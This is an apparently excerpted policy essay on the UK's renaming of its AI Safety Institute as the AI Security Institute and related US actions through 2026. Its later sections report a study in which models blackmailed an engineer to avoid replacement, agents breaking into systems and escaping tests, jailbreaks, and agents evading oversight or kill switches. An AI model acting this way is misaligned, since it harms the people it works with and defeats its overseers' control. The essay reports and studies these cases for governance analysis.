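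## The UK renames its AI Safety Institute, 2023 to February 2025

When the UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wrote in the founding paper, "Both AI safety and security are in scope". In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Ministers said the new name was just a better description of the work, while critics thought the institute was giving up part of its job.

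### What the institute was for

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test the most advanced systems, carry out its own safety research and share what it learned with ministers, companies and other governments. It was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one. It relied on companies to volunteer access to their models.

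The founding paper set out four areas for the first tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, or how much a system could help someone who wanted to commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts**, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security**, or how well a system's safeguards and the protection of its weights stood up to attack.
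- **Loss of control**, or whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

Dual-use capabilities and attacks on safeguards would fit a security agency's work, because both involve someone who means harm. Most of the societal impacts could occur without an attacker. The government also treated loss of control as a possible accident, and hoped that testing would help to "avoid such accidents".

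Ministers gave some of the four areas more weight than others. The UK government launched AISI at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and its *AI Safety Summit introduction* names only misuse and loss of control as the summit's main subjects, leaving other harms largely to bodies such as the OECD. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that the institute itself would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely, according to eWeek.

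The AI Safety Institute did start work on societal harms. In an early progress report, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts. According to Meyer's Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), the institute also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services used it.

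### Munich, 14 February 2025

By February 2025, the UK had a Labour government, Donald Trump was US president again, and the series of summits that began at Bletchley had reached Paris. US vice president JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports his remark alongside the institute's change of name. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, but the UK and the US refused. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

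Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, names the same risks that Kyle later listed for the parliamentary committee: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It does not mention persuasion or disinformation, which the founding paper had listed among the dangerous capabilities to test for.

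The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its subjects would be the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of such images found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year.

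AISI would also work with three security bodies: the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The last of these, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help it assess whether advanced models' scientific abilities could be put to harmful use. This partly continued the institute's original approach. The founding paper had promised to draw on defence and national security experts, and had argued that only governments could run certain tests because the tests required very sensitive knowledge.

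The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A different team, the government's new Sovereign AI unit, had arranged it, and Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it the day before. The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is voluntary and not legally binding. It mostly covers using AI to help people find public services and information, but also includes plans for science, start-ups and supply chains. It mentions AISI once, to confirm that the institute and Anthropic will keep studying the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems.

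Kyle put the two announcements together because, he told the conference, businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, and "security and innovation go hand in hand". On this view, AISI helps the economy by making people confident enough to adopt AI. The founding paper had made the same argument about safety in 2023, but the link with growth was now much more prominent.

### "Won't change"

In the press release, Kyle promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", while his department wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if AISI had not been focusing on those subjects before.

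Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair since its foundation, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

They were right about freedom of speech, which the founding paper did not list as a subject for testing. But the paper did list biased outputs and systemic discrimination under one of its four areas, and AISI had hired a senior scientist to lead that area. The best defence of Kyle's promise is that one topic within one area is not a "focus". He worded his written statement with similar care, saying that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. But if AISI had been doing some work on bias and was now going to stop, its work had changed, even if most of its staff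 would notice no difference.

Hogarth's statement is harder to judge because it depends on what "security" means. Of the summit's two priorities, misuse counts as security under almost any definition. Loss of control counts only if a misaligned system is an adversary, as Christiano and Yampolskiy had suggested in different ways, or if "security" means protecting the country from anything that seriously threatens it. Kyle seems to have had the second sense in mind. In Munich he spoke of risks to "our people, their way of life", and to the country's sovereignty and stability, but did not claim that misaligned systems resemble hackers. He defined a security problem by how much harm it could do to the nation, whereas Lin and colleagues define it by intent.

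The press release never mentions loss of control, so Meyer's article, first published hours before the speech, reported that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of AI running amok. But in the speech, Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic". He cited the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

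Kyle repeated the warning on 24 February in his letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The minister responsible had now told both security officials and Parliament that AISI would study loss of control, a danger with no attacker. He still gave it less prominence than crime. He raised it towards the end of both the speech and the letter, and announced no new team or partner for it.

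In the same letter, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through work to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. These programmes may be useful, but they could not easily replace what AISI had been set up to do. AISI could test leading companies' models, sometimes before release, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone else would use such access to look for bias. The arrangement also depended on a department that the government announced in July 2026 it would scrap, moving AI policy and dealings with AISI to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026).

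### A clearer focus, or a narrower one

Some observers agreed with ministers that the institute was mainly adding to its existing work. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) describes a "broadened role", in which AISI would go beyond the more existential risks of AI models and also monitor their use for fraud and child sexual abuse. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also saw continuity but criticized it, complaining that the government was "doubling down" on a focus on narrow AI risk. Bhatti would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good ways of using AI.

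AISI's later description of itself fits this reading fairly well. The institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The mission statement does not refer to crime or national security.

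Others read the announcement as a retreat. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. This objection is awkward for Kyle, who wanted AISI to build public confidence, because people may lose trust in AI when a system wrongly stops their benefits just as easily as when a criminal uses one to defraud them.

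The strongest evidence for a retreat came later, from changes in AISI's wording. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and had dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare. The two phrases suggest different research. Someone who studies societal impacts may ask which groups a system treats unfairly, while AISI describes its resilience work as asking how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI. Researchers asking that second question could conclude that a hospital is coping well even if its software consistently gives one group of patients worse advice.

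Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, defines security as protection from malicious outsiders. By that definition, she goes too far in adding that AISI and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks", because AISI still works on alignment and loss of control. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which overlaps with its old work on manipulation. In the security press, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, which has a section headed "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", makes a similar mistake. It reports that AISI would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, but the remit described in the government's press release was wider.

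The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, was less worried about bias than about malfunctions. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it objected that the risks on the government's list all have a clear perpetrator. An AI system might also fail while running a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial market, with nobody to blame. The group compared studying only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

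That criticism is fair to the press release but only partly fair to the speech. An agent might delete 4,000 customer records because of a planted page, a learned aim or a vague instruction. The list in the press release covers the planted page, since that is a cyber-attack. Kyle's remarks about the models themselves cover the learned aim, at least if a more capable system had one. Neither the press release nor the speech clearly covers ordinary accidents such as the vague instruction.

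Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Khlaaf (2025) saw the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security. Such models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive information from a model trained on it. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks but feared that "under the banner of security" it would examine the systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

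The Anthropic agreement gives that fear some basis, because the government was now exploring how to use Claude while one of its institutes tested Anthropic's models. But the evidence is limited. The memorandum includes no defence work and doesn't commit the government to buying anything, and AISI had ruled out declaring any system safe in its founding paper. An official or a company could still treat a test by AISI as approval. Khlaaf's objection to the new institute was in effect a security argument, that a government concerned about national security should be slow to put insecure models into its armed forces.

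### A signal to Washington

Many commentators thought the new name was meant partly for the Trump administration. Meyer described a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with it. The timing supports this, since the renaming came in the same week as Vance's speech and the joint refusal to sign in Paris. Ministers also delayed a planned AI bill. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that the delay was an attempt to please the administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that the media linked such moves to hopes of avoiding American tariffs.

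The remark about freedom of speech may be better evidence than the timing. AISI had not set out to test how models affect free speech, so a promise not to focus on it would reassure only people who suspected the institute of censorship. That suspicion was widespread among US Republicans, and the Center for AI Policy observed that some people now took "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a "highly partisan issue". Kyle insisted in Munich that AISI's staff were scientists who were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

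No published document shows that the US government asked for the change, however, and the US institute still had "safety" in its name in February. The dislike of the word was not entirely Trump's doing either, since Axios noted that a bipartisan bill to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" had advanced out of a congressional committee in 2024. A minister who only wanted to please Vance would also have had little reason to warn an international audience that losing control of AI would be catastrophic. American politics probably explains the timing of the announcement and its disclaimers better than it explains AISI's research.

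### The American institute drops "safety"

The US institute was in a weaker position. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and its staff were not invited to the Paris summit. A week after Munich, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting it in mass firings of recently hired officials.

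At the end of May 2025, officials were planning to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, which would have kept the word "safety". An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But on 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

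The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) resembles the British announcement in some ways. CAISI would test AI systems for national security risks, make voluntary agreements with companies and work with defence and intelligence agencies. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The differences are larger. Kyle presented security as the purpose of AISI, while Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a job AISI never had. Lutnick's statement has nothing like Kyle's passage on loss of control. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems, where a foreign power might have planted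 a backdoor. An American model that had accidentally learned an unwanted aim would have to come under CAISI's more general task of finding vulnerabilities in US and foreign systems.

*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. Rachovitsa reported that NIST had told scientists who worked with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. She also saw a problem with the word "demonstrable", because a risk that nobody is allowed to study will remain speculative. This matters most for loss of control, which nobody can fully demonstrate without it happening. Researchers can show only the abilities and tendencies that might lead to it, and finding those takes deliberate research.

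### A network without either word

The two countries also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members had launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical bodies that aimed to "advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025) that, after the British and American changes, members discussed renaming the network as well. They met in Canada in mid-2025, he said, but some opposed the idea and it failed. Rachovitsa attributes the proposal to the US and the UK, and quotes the same official's response to the tensions: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

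By October, though, he was telling MLex that the institutes' attention had been shifting towards the malicious use of AI and away from hypothetical threats. The members met in San Diego in early December, and their network's name did change, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI announced the new name on 8 December 2025, and the UK government confirmed it the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

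The official explanation was that the science of testing had to keep up with the technology, and the South Korean official told MLex that the main aim was to adjust the network's priorities to a fast-changing field. Members who had resisted the first proposal probably also found it easier to accept a name without "safety" or "security" in it. The UK, which had co-led the network's two most recent joint testing exercises, took over as coordinator. According to Rachovitsa, the US had taken part in neither exercise.

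## 2025 and 2026: what the security framing brought in money, access and powers

The institutional claim is that security bodies and security law should lead on AI risk. One way to test it is to look at what those bodies have obtained and what they can do with it. By December 2026, a UK institute had had "security" in its name for nearly two years, and the US government had used export controls, a national security tool, to take two leading AI models out of use.

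### Money and staff

AISI was well funded before it was renamed a security institute. Its founding paper promised to maintain the Frontier AI Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. In June 2025, four months after the renaming, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department to which AISI then belonged, called this "continued investment" in its annual report. The money covers the four years to March 2030 and averages £60 million a year, about 0.4% of the department's research budget.

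Staff numbers rose faster. In May 2024 the government counted more than 30 technical staff at the institute, and DSIT's report for the year to March 2026 gives more than 100. The institute was renamed roughly midway through that period, so the two figures can't show whether the new name helped recruitment. Growth may have slowed by October 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still put the number at "over a hundred" in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

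The clearest increase in AISI's budget came that same month. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, half as much again as the 2025 settlement. A larger figure that has circulated since, "another £500 million", is not AISI's budget. It comes from *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out proposals on human control of AI on 30 November. The office wrote that the Budget of 28 October had put that sum behind AI testing, AI-powered cyber-defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The security items in the Treasury's announcement and in Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, add up to £479 million, which the office probably rounded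 up.

| Recipient | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AISI | 120 | Testing advanced models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents to improve cyber-defences |
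| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
| Public services | 24 | Cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities |

AISI gets about a quarter of the money. Much of the rest would be worth spending even if no AI system ever developed an unwanted aim, because ordinary criminals also attack hospitals that run old software. Better defences would also make it harder for a misaligned agent to break in, so this spending has some relevance to AI safety, but it doesn't make such an agent less likely. The National Agentic Security Unit, which gets about 8% of the total, comes closest to addressing the concern about AI systems' own aims, since it would have work to do even if nobody attacked anything.

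AISI can use its share. In July 2026 it warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in a cyber-attack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Estimates of a model's abilities depend partly on how much computing power the testers can afford, so a low-budget test may wrongly reassure ministers.

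The biosecurity initiative brings a different problem, because part of the country's defence against biological threats will rely on gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI has to judge. The initiative's new laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using the two companies' models. Nothing suggests that the credits have influenced a test, but the government has a reason to avoid quarrelling with companies from which it expects such a large gift.

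### Access on request

AISI also had access to unreleased models before it was renamed. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. By 2026 its access was broader. DSIT reported that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that it used them to identify risks.

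None of this gave AISI a legal right to see a model. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, answered that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. Under that approach a health regulator oversees AI systems used in hospitals, but nobody can demand to examine a general-purpose model before its developer releases it. Three months later Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI's advisory role would expand to include binding regulatory functions. She replied by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research.

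This position proved weak in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI lost its access for 17 days. It had no legal power to compel the companies and needed Washington to relent. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

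The security framing may have made this interruption more likely. A government that regards the most capable models as national security assets has a reason to keep them from foreigners, including an allied country's testers. Harriet Farlow had feared something similar. But AISI has depended on goodwill since 2023, and its new name did not change that.

Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

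Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted providers of AI testing, and that it invest in new fields such as verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Evaluators in several countries, including the US, already use Inspect, AISI's free set of testing tools, and no government can easily take away that kind of influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom AISI recruits at lower salaries than the private sector offers. Each new duty increases that risk.

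### Closer to the security services

AISI did gain a place near the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. By February 2026, AISI's interim director was Adam Beaumont, according to an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Beaumont had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs.

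In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI worked with "the national security community", according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's partnership with the NCSC took on a more specific task on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the two bodies would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The results of AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory are harder to judge. The laboratory was not among the four bodies that issued the October measures, but secret work would leave little public trace.

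### Rules that already existed

Governments can also apply security rules quickly because many already exist. At the end of January 2025 the UK published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Companies that follow them assess threats, protect their supply chains, document their data and models, test their systems and monitor their systems' behavior. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. A hospital buying an AI system can write such a standard into the contract, and an auditor can check whether the supplier has met it.

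The code would help in some cases where nobody is attacking. Under it, companies should give an AI system only the permissions it needs, which would have limited the damage when an agent deleted 4,000 customer records, whatever the cause. But an auditor can't use the code to find out whether the agent had learned an unwanted aim. A company could protect, document and carefully update its model, following every principle in the code, and the model could still be misaligned.

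American agencies adapted existing security practice in a similar way. In October 2026 NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, the usual stages of handling a cyber-attack. A security team can follow these steps without first working out whether the agent was hijacked, misunderstood an order or pursued an aim of its own. The team may need to know the cause later, when the company decides whether it is safe to switch the agent back on.

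The UK's main binding measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for poor security. The duties apply to whoever runs a service and do not require an AI developer to show that a model pursues the right aims.

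On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules against loss of control, which it described as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report near misses. The other measures were more conventional. Ministers wanted to extend two pilots that had used AI to help find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Narayan said a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time needed to repair a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

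The plan to cover loss of control is a real concession to people who worry about AI systems' own aims, but its value depends on how the law defines an incident. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer records had worked for a water company. If a planted web page caused the deletions, the company was attacked and would have to report the attack if it was serious. If a learned aim caused them, the company lost the same records without any attacker, and its duty to report would depend on the definition. If a limit on deletions had stopped the agent after 50 records, nobody would have to report anything unless the law also covered near misses. The company might then restart the agent without telling anyone who could warn the agent's other users.

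Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless organisations monitor their agents as they run, because agents' breaches have often come to light months later. Her company has an interest in selling security products, but the argument is sound, since nobody can report an incident they have not noticed. An executive at Okta, which sells identity software, wanted lawmakers to consider kill switches for rogue agents in the bill. These would work on a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one, unless the agent prevented people from using them.

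By 30 November the plan had advanced little in public. The Prime Minister's Office described only one amendment, a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services. Koopman reports that ministers will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The consultation could eventually put pressure on developers if it leads to a rule that makes them liable for what their agents do.

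### Two models withdrawn

The US government moved much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday it received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to shut off both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities as they logged in, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Michael Aaron Cody describes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

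The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Officials could therefore restrict access to technology within a company without waiting for Congress to pass a law about AI. They lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

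The strongest evidence for the institutional claim is that the Commerce Department made a developer improve its safeguards within weeks, whereas AISI can only advise developers to do so. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called this use of export controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

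The reported reason for the order makes it a less impressive example of risk management. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to October 2025, so by that standard officials could have withdrawn almost any leading model. They presumably also considered how much harm these two could do, but nobody has published the threshold, so companies cannot prepare for it. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) presents the episode as further evidence that the US needs a more stable system of regulation.

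Export controls also leave large gaps:

- They decide who may use a model, and a model with an unwanted aim can delete an American company's records as easily as a foreign one's. Anthropic's models went offline at home only because it could not sort its users.
- They would not necessarily stop a developer's American staff from running a dangerous model inside the company.
- They cannot recall copies of open-weight models, so they work only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.
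- They lose much of their effect when other suppliers offer something similar. Cody thinks this is why the June order was so hard to sustain.

A government could fill some of these gaps by making developers submit models for review before release, regardless of who will use them. The US has moved in that direction without saying so clearly. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

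Conner objects mainly to the framework's secrecy. It was still unpublished in mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question had practical importance for AISI, which had just spent 17 days without new models. Security work often needs some confidentiality, as Bieder and Pettersen Gould observed, and there are good reasons to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, but those reasons don't justify keeping the rules from a company or an ally. Britain has a better record on openness, since AISI publishes many of its findings.

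It is also unclear which security body would lead. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had no visible part in the White House's latest AI security project. Yet a report described in Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) had proposed in August that CISA take charge of protecting the AI industry. The government would designate AI as critical infrastructure, like energy or water, giving companies access to federal services that help defend models and data centres against cyber-attack. This would protect AI companies from intruders but would not, by itself, protect anyone from the companies' models.

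### Did the framing cause the gains?

A funding increase caused by AISI's new name would probably have come soon after the renaming in February 2025. The £240 million settlement came at about the right time, but DSIT presented it as a continuation. The extra £120 million came 20 months after the renaming, at the end of a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected this funding to the break-ins, reporting that they had put pressure on governments to act.

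Ministers' language changed over the same months. In May 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was ensuring responsible AI through AISI, a wider testing industry and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. By October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The institute had the same name on both dates, so the name cannot explain the change. The measures also fit the incidents closely, since one would expect a government that had just seen agents escape from tests to want a unit for rogue agents and a plan for reporting near misses.

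AISI's earlier work is an equally plausible explanation for its growing access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of testing in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report appeared in December 2025, so more than half of that testing took place under the institute's old name. Companies had by then seen what the institute could do, and as their models became more capable, they had more to gain from outside experts who could find dangerous flaws before release. Having "security" in its name also did not protect AISI when the White House wanted its own agencies to go first.

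Even the code of practice came out two weeks before the government renamed the institute. The government was clearly already interested in AI security, and the new name may have been more a result of that interest than a cause of anything.

Greater capability probably explains the American action better than the incidents do, because the June order came before most of the break-ins became public. But the security framing was a legal condition for that action, since officials can use export controls to protect national security or foreign policy interests. They could not easily have used them against a model that discriminated against job applicants, however strong the evidence. The US institute did not have "security" in its name, though, and the government could use the power anyway.

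In the UK, the security framing may have helped most by protecting the government's AI institute from cuts. The Trump administration was planning mass firings at the US institute, and a British government that wanted good relations with Trump might have been tempted to let its own institute shrink. Kyle's emphasis on security gave ministers a reason to keep funding it. This is a guess, because no published document shows that ministers considered cuts. If the guess is right, the renaming preserved a team that the government badly needed in the summer of 2026.

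The security framing probably also influenced what the government bought after the incidents alarmed it. Ministers already had cyber-defence pilots to expand and a cyber bill before Parliament. About a third of the Budget's security money went to cyber-defence, and the first legal proposals went through the bill. A government that saw the same incidents mainly as product-safety failures might have started with the developers and given AISI's hundred experts the right to inspect models before release.

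## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that break into computer systems

The break-ins that alarmed ministers in the summer of 2026 are also the best test so far of the identity claim, the claim that AI safety problems and security problems are the same. Christiano and Pope had argued mostly about systems that did not yet exist. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers without any outsider directing them, and the developers had published long accounts of what happened. Readers could now ask of real cases who the adversary had been and whether fixing the security also fixed the model.

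### Models as insiders

Some of the vocabulary came from Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. The study described language models as possible "insider threats", the security term for people who misuse access that an organisation has given them.

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model working for a fictional company reads in its emails that the model is about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

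These rates don't predict how often models would blackmail anyone at work. The researchers deliberately gave the models only two options, failing or doing harm, whereas a real job usually offers others, such as complaining to a manager. The study does show that models from more than one developer behaved this way.

The insider comparison appealed to security specialists because a company's usual defences are designed to keep outsiders out, and an agent with legitimate access is already inside. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) develops the idea furthest. It defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acts against people's intentions because of a goal it picked up in training, without any outside adversary. On this account, the closest human equivalent is an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong idea of what the organisation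 wants, and who passes every security check and does good work until something unusual happens.

The sincere employee is a better description of misalignment than a bribed one would be, but it also weakens the case for calling misalignment a security problem, because Lin and colleagues require an adversary who intends harm and the sincere employee doesn't. The survey adds that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in tests. By contrast, most of the known break-ins by real agents in 2026 happened during tests.

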